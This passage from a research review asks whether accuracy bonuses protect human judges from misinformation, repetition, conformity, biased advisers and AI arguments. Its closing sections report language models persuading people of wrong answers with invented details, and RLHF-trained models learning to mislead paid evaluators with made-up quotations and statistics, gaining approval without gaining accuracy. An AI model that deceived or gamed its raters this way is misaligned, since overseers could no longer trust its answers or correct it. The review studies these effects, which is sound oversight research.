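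A week later, 1,147 participants judged the same four posts and two new ones, without any rewards. Those who had earlier been paid for correct answers scored 0.93, compared with 0.75 for those paid for searching and 0.68 for those who had had no reward. These scores are weak evidence for Qian and colleagues' conclusion that rewarding results builds more lasting skill. The advantage over the group without a reward was borderline statistically significant, and the people paid for correct answers right-clicked no more than that group did, about twice in six posts. They may also have simply remembered the answers to the four repeated posts, because seeing their bonus on the screen the first time had told them which answers were right. The badge group, which had received the same information without the money, scored 0.94.

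### Giving paid judges an AI analysis

Judges who won't search for information could be given it along with the item. *Fighting Misinformation with Artificial Intelligence — and Maybe Cash* (Nagelhout, 2025) describes an experiment in which Max Lu and Bertrand Schneider of Harvard tried this with 300 participants. Some received $1 for taking part, while others had a chance of winning $250. Some could also open an AI-generated analysis of each headline's credibility.

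People offered only the chance of $250 did worse than the control group, because they spotted false headlines about as well but recognised fewer of the true ones. Lu and Schneider describe them as more sceptical without being more discerning. This is the opposite of the Cambridge result, where payment helped people accept true news. The AI analysis on its own made no noticeable difference, but people who had both the analysis and the chance of $250 did better than the control group.

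We would expect this pattern if payment motivates people and the analysis informs them. However, 300 people is a small sample to split among several groups, and Nagelhout gives no effect sizes and does not explain how the chance of winning depended on accuracy. If people can't tell whether better answers improve their chances, a large prize might distract them in a way that a dollar per answer would not.

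One in four people with access to the AI analysis never opened it, and participants gave nearly half of their answers without looking at it. When they did use it, agreeing with it made a correct answer much more likely, because the analysis was usually right. If the analysis had been wrong but convincing, motivated participants who followed it would have done worse.

### When looking things up is impossible

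Some researchers have tried to stop people from looking up answers, to measure how payment affects their use of what they already know. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed Americans in 2004 and 2008 about facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. To limit searching, they allowed 60 seconds per question in the first survey and 45 in the second, with one extension for those who had not answered. A bonus of $1 or $2 per correct answer still raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5%.

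Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, chose claims that participants were unlikely to have seen before. They took 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals, summarised each in the length of a tweet, and altered half of them to contradict the evidence. In the first study, 350 Americans received either a flat $1.50 or the same fee plus a bonus that rose by 10 cents for each correct verdict and fell by 10 cents for each mistake. In the second, 402 people judged the same statements, and the researchers raised the gain or loss per verdict to $1.50.

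| | Study 1: flat fee | Study 1: 10 cents | Study 2: flat fee | Study 2: $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, suits own side: accepted | 68.1% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| True, suits other side: accepted | 40.0% | 46.5% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| False, suits own side: accepted | 52.1% | 41.8% | 51.2% | 44.8% |
| False, suits other side: accepted | 26.2% | 25.2% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| All verdicts correct, weighting the four kinds equally | 57% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

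Payment added about four percentage points in the first study and three in the second, even though the second study's bonus was much larger. The comparison is inexact because the studies recruited from different platforms, but it fits the earlier argument that money stops helping once ability is the limit. For example, most people cannot work out the result of an obscure sociology paper, however motivated they are.

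Unlike the Cambridge team, Stein and colleagues found that payment made people less likely to accept false claims that suited their own side. Acceptance fell by about ten points with the small bonus and six with the large one. It isn't clear why the two studies differ. It may matter that Stein's participants accepted about half of these claims to begin with, which left plenty of room for improvement, and that each mistake cost them money. Payment can lower the false positive rate on some kinds of item, so the Cambridge result should not be taken as a general rule.

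### Honest answers or better judgment

A bonus that only discourages expressive responding makes answers more accurate without improving anyone's judgment. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about how much of the effect of payment comes from reducing expressive responding.

Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber argued in 2015 that much of the apparent disagreement between Democrats and Republicans was "partisan cheerleading". Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation when the political stakes* (2024) recounts that in their experiment, paying about 17 cents per correct answer cut the gap between the parties by more than half. Prior and colleagues were less sure that people were being insincere. They thought some might be making a convenient guess, which a bonus could lead them to reconsider.

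Their 2008 survey also included a group that was offered no bonus but read an appeal, partly in red type, to answer as accurately as they could. The excess of party-friendly errors was 9.9 percentage points in the control group, 3.8 with a $2 bonus and 3.4 with the appeal, so the appeal reduced partisan bias about as much as the bonus did. But the share of correct answers was almost the same with the appeal (33.5%) as without it (33.2%). People who read the appeal made about as many mistakes as the control group, but spread them more evenly between the parties. A fall in partisan bias is therefore poor evidence that judges have become more accurate.

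Both forms of encouragement reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics. These people may have had better information to draw on, or they may have been cheerleading the most. Later research, however, has not supported the idea that cheerleading grows with education. *Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham, 2026) reanalysed data from 44 studies that had tried to reduce expressive responding by paying people, appealing to their honesty or using other methods. On average, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from about 19% of the answer scale to 14%. It did not shrink more among strong partisans or more educated people, although both the cheerleading and the convenient-guess explanations predict that it would.

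Payment was one of the more effective methods, with an average reduction of about a third. Two experiments varied the size of the bonus, and neither gave convincing evidence that more money worked better. Three experiments compared payment with a simple request for accuracy or honesty. Payment was clearly better in the Cambridge team's experiment and no better in the other two.

Some people do misreport. In one study that Graham covers, researchers showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. Researchers can separate misreporting from convenient guessing by mentioning the bonus only after people have read the question. By then, people may already have formed a convenient guess, but they can still decide whether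 to report it honestly. This method works only for the first question, because after that people expect to be paid.

Stein and colleagues think that most of the remaining disagreement is sincere. In their first two studies, between 66% and 78% of the partisan difference survived payment. Their third study, with 592 people, tested whether participants were unsure and were using their politics to break the tie. Calling a statement false now paid nothing either way, while calling it true earned money if it was true and lost money if it was false. Someone who puts the probability that a statement is true at p, and who can win r or lose s by accepting it, should accept it when

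p × r > (1 − p) × s,

which simplifies to p > s/(r + s). One group could win $1.50 or lose 50 cents, so its members should have accepted anything they thought at least 25% likely to be true. For a second group, which could win or lose $1.50, the threshold was 50%. A third could win 50 cents or lose $1.50, which made it 75%.

Payment reduced the bias most in the third group, whose members could safely reject anything they were unsure about. The bias fell by 39% for true statements and 44% for false ones, which suggests that some people had been guessing. But more than half of it remained. If participants had relied on their politics only when unsure, the bias should have largely disappeared in this group, so many must have been fairly confident in what their politics led them to believe.

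Other evidence also suggests that paid judges keep much of their bias. The economists Charles Angelucci, Michel Gutmann and Andrea Prat gave news quizzes to 10,094 Americans and offered everyone $1 per correct answer. Using a model, they estimated that people were still 4% more likely to pick the true story if it favoured their party, and 11% more likely just before the 2020 election, Nieman Lab reports. Because everyone could earn the dollar, the quizzes don't show how biased people would have been without it.

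### Judges with no party to support

Most rating work gives people no political party to favor, so the reductions in partisan bias are little evidence of how payment affects it. The experiments with science posts are more informative because, although some of their topics are politically charged, such as climate change, others, such as nutrition, give people much less reason to take sides. Payment improved accuracy in those experiments by up to 6.6 percentage points and made people spend longer on each post, so it probably improves judgment as well as honesty.

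Even so, a bonus has limited effect when people sincerely believe something false. Stein and colleagues' participants had real money at stake and still accepted 45% of the false statements that suited their own side. Their politics made those statements plausible to them, and a well-written explanation from an AI might do the same to a rater. People in either situation can't tell from the bonus which of their beliefs to check.

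## Experiments in which paid judges face misleading cues and advisers

Researchers can randomly choose who sees a statement twice, who hears a wrong answer from other people, and who gets advice from someone with a reason to mislead. If they also randomly choose who is paid for accuracy, they can test whether payment weakens these influences. Headline experiments can't measure exactly how far politics shifts each judgment, because researchers can't randomly assign people a political party.

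### Statements that people have seen before

People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, even if nobody has argued for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and the usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process and therefore feels truer.

Brashier and Rand (2021), in *Illusory Truth Occurs Even with Incentives for Accuracy*, ran two experiments with 1,188 participants. Repetition misled people whether or not they could earn money for correct answers, even when each item came with a reminder of the possible reward. Payment depended on one judgment picked at random from 16, so each judgment may have seemed to matter little.

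In another experiment, researchers recruited 321 people on a university campus and showed each person 60 statements for a second and a half apiece. Participants then judged whether those statements and 60 new ones were true, knowing that half were false. One group gained 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each mistake, so a perfect score was worth €12 on top of a €4 fee. A second group gained or lost half as much, and a third received only the fee.

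Participants called 63% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones. Repetition raised acceptance by 12.1 percentage points in the two bonus groups and by 13.4 points in the group without a bonus. That small difference was borderline significant in an unplanned test, but a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about six to one. Participants playing for the highest stakes seemed to try harder, taking 4.2 seconds per judgment instead of 3.8.

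The participants had little knowledge to draw on. Across all groups, they accepted 59% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones (a d′ of about 0.1). Repetition affected their verdicts about three times as much as the truth did. Judges who know so little have nothing better than familiarity to rely on, however hard they try. A rater who sees the same false claim in dozens of AI answers might also come to find it plausible, and these results give little reason to expect that a bonus would prevent this.

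What people do when they first see a claim may matter more. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, had people rate the truth of statements at first sight, and in some conditions this removed the later effect of repetition. Raters have an advantage over people scrolling through a news feed because their job is to judge. But an AI answer may contain twenty claims and get a single rating, so a rater can easily read a claim without considering whether it is true.

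### A month's income for a correct answer

Bonuses of a few cents or euros may be too small to have an effect. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested a much larger bonus with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some students could earn 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others 13,000 shillings ($130), slightly more than the median participant's monthly income. The researchers randomly assigned the bonuses by session. All the students had first answered a different set of questions for a flat fee, so task order could have affected comparisons between bonus and no bonus, which makes them less reliable.

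The questions covered four well-known errors in reasoning:

- **Trusting a first impression.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
- **Neglecting base rates.** One per cent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, and most people guess much higher.
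- **Testing a rule badly.** Participants chose which cards to turn over to test the claim that every even-numbered card is green on the other side. They needed the even number and the brown card, but people often pick the green one.
- **Anchoring.** Participants saw a number near 20 or near 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number. They then estimated an unrelated quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

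The base-rate and card problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one. The intuitive card problem was about enforcing the legal drinking age in a bar.

| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus (percentage points) | Extra time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 38% | +9.9 | 56 seconds |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 | 142 seconds |
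| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 | 191 seconds |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 52 seconds |
| Cards, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 | 29 seconds |

Across all the tasks, including anchoring, the larger bonus increased response times by 39%, but performance improved by a statistically significant amount only on the bat-and-ball puzzles. A group of 68 researchers and students with experience of experimental economics had predicted that performance would be about 25% higher with the large bonus than with the small one. The data rule out gains of more than three or four points on the abstract problems, but not gains of 14 to 18 points on the intuitive ones, so the larger bonus may have helped on those too.

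Enke and colleagues think that most participants did not know the right way to look at the problem, and that extra effort does not easily fix this. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, adding up the prices is enough to catch the wrong answer. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120, not 110. Checking an answer to the breast cancer question requires knowing how to combine the base rate with the test's error rates, and someone who doesn't know how may spend extra time applying the wrong method. Across the tasks, an extra minute on a question was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in correct answers.

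Overconfidence may have made this worse. On the card problems, students' confidence averaged 6.2 out of 7, although only 14% of their answers to the abstract version were correct. Confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. Enke and colleagues suggest that participants may have partly realised that more effort wasn't helping, but also point out that people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to look for a better one.

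The anchoring task most resembles persuasion because the researchers could compare people who saw different numbers at each level of pay. Each extra point in the number participants saw raised their estimates by 0.49 points with the small bonus and 0.51 points with the large one. With either bonus, people who saw a number near 80 gave estimates about 30 points higher than people who saw a number near 20. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to roughly 30% in this effect, but a hundredfold increase in pay clearly did not come close to removing it.

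### Wrong answers from other people

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing confederates, who were secretly working for the researcher, give an obviously wrong answer. *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) reports two studies that used a modified version of this set-up to test whether incentives for accuracy make people less likely to follow a wrong answer. The studies also varied the difficulty of the task.

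The incentives made participants less likely to follow the confederates' wrong answers when the task was easy, but more likely to follow them when it was difficult. The model of following and checking predicts the increase for judges who cannot check well enough. Participants did not know that the confederates were wrong on purpose, and someone struggling with a task can reasonably assume that several people who agree have seen something they missed.

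This result deserves some caution because a single team ran both studies, and the decrease in conformity on easy tasks comes from the first study alone. The increase on difficult tasks appeared in both. Measuring an effect that changes direction with difficulty also takes many participants, probably more than a 1990s laboratory study of conformity would have had. The incentives were meant to make the task feel important, so a bonus that people barely notice might have less effect.

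A group also differs from a single text. According to LibreTexts' *Situational Determinants Of Conformity*, Asch varied the number of confederates from 1 to 16 and found that participants gave more wrong answers when the majority was larger. Several people who agree look like several pieces of evidence, while an AI answer is only one. Contradicting a group is also uncomfortable. On an easy task, where participants can see that the group is wrong, this discomfort is probably the main reason they go along with it, and paying them for accuracy gives them a reason to tolerate the discomfort. Raters who read a text in private feel much less of this pressure, so payment has less pressure to offset.

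The result for difficult tasks seems more likely to apply to text, because it requires only that judges think the source knows better than they do. But people may trust a machine less readily than their peers, just as the paid participants in the honours experiment gave up on their formula. A text can also give reasons, whereas Asch's confederates only stated an answer. Reasons may persuade judges who can't follow them, though they help other judges spot mistakes.

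### Advisers who profit from a wrong answer

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) studied advisers who could support a false claim with an explanation. They recruited people through Prolific and paired them as adviser and investor for ten rounds. In each round, both saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once in that time and that its yearly chance of success had been constant under each executive. The investor estimated the chance of success under the current executive.

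The investor first received a message from the adviser. The message gave a date for the change of executive and the company's chance of success before and after the change, and the adviser could lie about all three. A third of the advisers earned more when the investor's estimate was accurate, a third when it was high and a third when it was low. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

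Advisers could mislead because the date of the change was uncertain. In an example from the paper, the executive changed after year 6, and the chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate could say that the change came after year 3, so that the new executive gets credit for more of the good years. To fit the company's record, the adviser would also put the chance of success at 33% before the change and 72% after it.

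Compared with advisers who wanted accurate estimates, those who wanted high ones raised investors' estimates by 5.1 percentage points, and those who wanted low ones reduced them by 6.4 points. These advisers knew the true figures, so investors had some reason to listen to them. In a second version of the experiment, advisers knew nothing that investors didn't, and investors knew this, but the shifts were still 4.0 and 5.6 points. Each version had 180 investors.

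Investors did check the stories against the company's record. In a later part of the experiment, they chose between a story from a human adviser and one from a computer program. The program always gave the true current chance of success, but the rest of its story fitted the record well in some rounds and badly in others. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the program's story fitted well.

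Advisers seem to have expected this check. They adjusted the date and the earlier success rate so that their claims matched the record. When investors had to choose between a human adviser's story and the complete truth, they chose the story 49% of the time. Raters who check only whether an explanation fits the material in front of them could have the same difficulty, because a good persuader will have made the explanation fit.

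### Why paying everyone leaves the question open

Barron and Fries paid every investor for accuracy. On top of a £3.50 fee, investors could win £3.75 in one round chosen at random. If the true chance of success was T and the investor's estimate was x, both written as fractions, the probability of winning was

1 − (T − x)².

Under this rule, investors do best by reporting what they believe, but small errors cost them little. An estimate 20 points off still wins the bonus 96% of the time, so the error costs 15 pence on average. Moving five points away from their best estimate costs about a penny, and only if that round is the one that counts. Investors who wanted the bonus therefore had a reason to be roughly right, but hardly any financial reason to resist a shift of the size advisers produced.

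Barron and Fries also gave every investor a bonus for accuracy, so their experiment can't show how much the bonus reduced persuasion. When advisers knew the truth, estimates differed by 11.5 points between investors whose advisers wanted high estimates and those whose advisers wanted low ones. If the gap would have been 20 points with a flat fee, the bonus removed almost half of the effect. If it would have been 12 points, the bonus removed almost none, and if 8, the bonus made people easier to persuade.

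We can't fill the gap with a figure from another experiment, because the task, advisers and scale would all be different. The repetition experiments can show whether payment changes the effect of repetition, because the researchers varied payment within a single task. The investor experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that judges can be persuaded even when they are paid for accuracy.

### Telling judges about a conflict of interest

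Barron and Fries also tested three ways of protecting investors, each with 90 people. They compared each one with the version in which advisers knew the truth. In that version, investors with biased advisers were off by about 15 points on average.

| Protection | Change in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Investors learned what their adviser was paid to achieve | −0.7 |
| Investors formed their own explanation before reading the adviser's | +0.5 |
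| Advisers could not see the company's record | −0.1 |

All three changes were small enough to be due to chance. The second result is discouraging for employers who hope raters will resist a persuasive answer if they first work out their own.

Disclosing advisers' incentives made the gap much smaller between the estimates of investors whose advisers wanted high numbers and those whose advisers wanted low ones. Yet investors were no more accurate overall, probably because about 30% of the messages from biased advisers were true. Disclosure reduced the average error by about 1.6 points when the adviser had lied, but the error was about 2.4 points larger with disclosure when the adviser had told the truth, although that increase could be due to chance.

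Telling investors that an adviser profited from a high estimate made them harder to persuade, but their estimates were about as far from the truth as before. The disclosure gave them a reason to be suspicious, but no way to tell whether a particular message was false. The result resembles the imaginary training course described earlier, in which a judge accepted fewer false items and fewer true ones. It also shows why the size of a persuasion effect can be a poor guide to accuracy.

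Advisers in this test knew only that investors might learn about their incentives, so the experiment cannot show how advisers behave when they know disclosure is certain. They might become more honest, or they might exaggerate more to offset the suspicion they expect from investors.

### Choosing between two advisers

Raters who compare two AI answers must instead decide which of two sources to believe. In *The Expert and The Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020) gave students at two British universities 11 multiple-choice economics questions, using only those on which at least 70% of a sample of academic economists agreed.

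After answering each question, participants saw suggestions from two computerised advisers. In most sessions, the "Expert" had an 85% chance of giving the correct answer to each question. The "Charlatan" always gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of ordinary people, which was correct for six of the 11 questions. For example, one question asked what would happen to the price of apples, currently 100 pounds a kilo, if the government added a 24% tax. The popular answer was 124 pounds, but economists expect a price between 100 and 124 because sellers usually absorb part of a tax. Participants knew how accurate the advisers were but not which was which.

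Participants then chose one adviser to answer all 11 questions for them and received 80 pence for each correct answer. An Expert with 85% accuracy would earn them about £7.50 on average, and the Charlatan £4.80. In the first experiment, only 15% of the 69 participants chose the Expert.

That choice has some logic to it. If judges assume that everyone's mistakes are random, and know only that one adviser is more accurate than the other, they should expect the more accurate one to agree with them more often, as long as they do better than guessing themselves. Participants in the first experiment had no way of knowing that the Charlatan's mistakes were the ones most people make, and therefore likely to match their own.

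The second experiment told 203 participants how the Charlatan chose its answers, and that on average 63% of people in the survey had given the popular one. Participants could therefore expect to agree with the Charlatan about 63% of the time. Someone who gets 47% of the questions right should expect to agree with the Expert less often:

0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.43.

The first part is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same one of the three wrong answers. With this information, participants should have been suspicious of the adviser who agreed with them more. By the same formula, only people who get more than about 73% of the questions right should favor that adviser. The median participant claimed six correct answers out of 11, or 55%. Still, only 28% of participants chose the Expert.

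In the final stage, participants saw the correct answer after each question and could switch advisers before the next one. This feedback helped, but by the last question 46% of participants in the first experiment and 52% in the second were using the Expert. With ideal use of the evidence, 70% to 75% would have been using the Expert by then. Many had originally chosen the wrong adviser, and Alysandratos and colleagues could predict 73% of the choices by assuming that people count each adviser's correct answers but give their original choice a head start of 0.6 of an answer.

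In the second experiment, payment varied by university and was not randomly assigned. The 133 participants at the University of York earned money, while the 70 at the University of Southampton collected points with no cash value. A paid group at York chose the Expert more often in the later rounds than the Southampton group did, and Alysandratos and colleagues think money may have played a part. But the students might also have differed in other ways, such as how much economics they had studied. The experiment does not measure a persuasion effect, because it had no group that answered without advisers and it recorded which adviser people chose, not how far their beliefs moved.

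People who chose the Charlatan and people who chose the Expert gave similar estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly, but those who chose the Charlatan overestimated their scores by more. An adviser who made the same mistakes as they did would have looked reliable to them.

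## Experiments in which paid judges face AI arguments and suggestions

The advisers in those experiments gave a bare answer or a short message in a fixed format. Language models can argue about almost any question, reply to objections and make up supporting details. These abilities could make them harder to resist, although a longer argument also gives a judge more to check.

### A quiz partner that may be lying

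In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had 888 Americans take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, and the rest discussed every question in a text chat with a partner, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. They had three minutes per question, and the rules banned web searches and AI tools.

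Some questions tested general knowledge, and others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or "The Ballet of the Swan". A third set required forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher two weeks later.

| Quiz taker's partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
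|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another participant, paid for persuading | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude's wrong arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, and its correct ones raised it by 12.2. Across both kinds of question, people who talked to Claude answered about 69% of questions correctly, no better than people working alone. But their average confidence was higher, at 78.9% compared with 66.5% for people working alone.

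In the model of following and checking, a judge who is right 70% of the time should not defer to a partner who is right half the time. The quiz takers didn't know how often Claude, their partner, was right, and Claude gave reasons for its answers. When one quiz taker was unsure whether Charles Darwin had sailed on the Beagle, Claude falsely replied that the ship was the Endeavour, and that people confuse the two because Darwin wrote about beagles.

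Knowing the subject only partly protected people from Claude's wrong arguments. Twelve of the questions were so easy that more than 90% of people working alone got them right. The wrong arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points across all the questions, but by only 10.9 when Liu and colleagues left out these twelve, so the loss was greater on the easy questions. Accuracy had further to fall there, but many people must have given up an answer they would have got right alone.

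In a second study, 559 people answered questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasts, and the AI model was DeepSeek v3. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 57.8% when the model argued for the wrong answer and 83.6% when it argued for the right one. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that successive models have become more persuasive, so current ones might mislead people more.

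Everyone received £5 and competed for another £10, which went to the most accurate quiz takers. There were 50 prizes for the roughly 700 people with a partner and 25 for the 180 without one, so the average person with a partner could expect to win about 70 pence. People who doubt they can finish near the top of a contest have little incentive to try harder. People working alone had better odds, so they may have tried a little harder, which would slightly exaggerate the harm from wrong arguments and understate the benefit from right ones.

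### Learning to discount the source

Quiz takers became better at resisting Claude as the quiz went on, although they didn't see the correct answers until the end. The share who followed its wrong arguments fell by 1.58 percentage points per question, a trend that would take it from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. About 30% of people working alone chose the wrong answer, so by this estimate the excess due to Claude fell by more than half.

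The quiz takers probably learned about their partner from the questions they could already answer. For example, someone who is certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia learns that their partner can be wrong when the partner denies it. Liu and colleagues found that after quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of Claude's recommendations they followed fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human partners did not lose influence in this way.

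Agreement with Claude's right answers fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could be chance. It should have fallen more if quiz takers had simply become suspicious of everything Claude wrote, so they seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because Claude's right arguments often supported what people already believed, and suspicion would not have changed their minds about that. These analyses were also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to them in advance.

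A rater who sees hundreds of answers from one model might learn about it in the same way. But Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time, which gave its partners far more chances to notice errors than a model that is wrong once in 20 answers would. Raters also often don't know which model wrote which answer, and they learn only from mistakes they recognise. If a model is reliable on the subjects a rater knows and unreliable on the others, the rater's experience will lead them to trust it too much.

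### Reasons given to hourly raters

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) paid annotators $15 an hour for a more ordinary rating job, which was to rate how plausible an answer to a common-sense question was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question asked where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the reference answer was the bedroom. The 100 questions came from two standard test sets, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each of two answers, one right and one wrong.

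| Question set | Arguments shown | Average rating of right answers | Average rating of wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social situations | In favour | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Social situations | For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
| General knowledge | None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| General knowledge | In favour | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
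| General knowledge | For and against | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Supportive arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers seem less plausible. Together, these effects cut the gap in perceived plausibility between right and wrong answers by more than 40%. Adding an argument against each answer did not restore the gap. Palta and colleagues suggest that right answers seemed less plausible because when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers take it to be no more than plausible.

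A change like this would affect comparisons as well as accept-or-reject verdicts, because a right answer with a smaller lead will lose more often. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different annotators, which could explain some of the difference. Everyone earned the same hourly rate, so the experiment doesn't show what an accuracy bonus would have changed.

### A bonus for catching the AI's mistakes

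Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did vary the payment in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the mistakes. Participants saw a table from a report with a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) Each person checked ten tables for £1.95, and a random half were told that the most accurate 10% would earn another 75 pence.

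The bonus made no meaningful difference. People who could earn it rejected slightly more of the AI's figures, including correct ones, and were no more accurate overall.

One possible reason is that the offer was weak, since a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence. Another is that people were already trying hard, as some said in messages to the researchers. Ability also seems to have limited how many errors they caught. They caught 82% of errors in which the figure was misspelt, for instance with two digits confused, and about 77% of those in which the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they could spot only by applying the definitions in the instructions.

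A little extra work influenced participants more than the small bonus did. Beck and colleagues required half of them to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this half rejected fewer figures, whether right or wrong. Correcting a figure meant certain, immediate work for a remote bonus.

Unlike the quiz takers paired with Claude, these participants did not seem to learn from early experience. The first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all right for others, but this had no clear effect on how they treated the remaining seven. Perhaps three figures were too few, or people who missed the mistakes could not learn from them.

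Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than the bonus did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI missed fewer mistakes but also rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone who tends to reject figures.

In the maze experiment described earlier, a bigger reward did reduce over-reliance, perhaps because it depended on each answer rather than on beating other people. Another experiment in the same paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested explanations that highlighted the route to the AI's suggested exit. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on smaller ones, which people could solve more easily by themselves.

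Those explanations were unusually helpful because whenever the AI was wrong, its highlighted route visibly went through a wall. In a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, the error is hidden. Payment might encourage people to look for it, but they would have to look much harder.

### Varying arguments and payment together

Liu and colleagues tested different arguments under a fixed incentive, and Beck and colleagues varied the incentive but supplied no arguments, so neither experiment can show whether payment protects people from AI arguments.

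An experiment that varied both the prize and Claude's arguments would have to be fairly large. In the quiz, the estimated 15-point effect of Claude's wrong arguments had a standard error of 2.6 points. If Liu and colleagues had added equally large groups on a flat fee, the difference between the effects with and without the prize would have had a standard error of about 3.7 points (2.6 × √2). If payment had changed the effect by 7.5 points, they would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require around 2,000 quiz takers, assuming their scores varied as much as in the original quiz. With fewer people, the experiment could easily find no significant difference even if payment gave useful protection.

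### Screened evaluators with money at stake

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment in this section that is closest to paid rating work, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF and asked paid evaluators to judge the models' answers from before and after training. They did not vary the payment, but the evaluators had several of the protections that survey participants lack.

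For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance website Upwork. All were native English speakers with experience answering questions about texts, and many were teachers, writers or editors. Each evaluated ten practice items. The team then dismissed raters who were too inaccurate, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and kept 35. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

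Evaluators saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. So evaluators could look up a quotation or search for a relevant paragraph, but could not read the whole passage carefully.

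The team used two reward models for this task. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments on the same kind of question. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In a separate programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Programs were rewarded automatically if they passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that people tended to write.

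| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with evaluations of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. With the first reward model, the share of incorrect judgments on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. This cost evaluators about 23 cents per item on average.

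Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the change didn't come from a few gullible people either.

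After training, the model argued better for its wrong answers. Its earlier arguments sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. The later ones were more consistent and included invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the model made up figures for the economic benefits, and an evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing.

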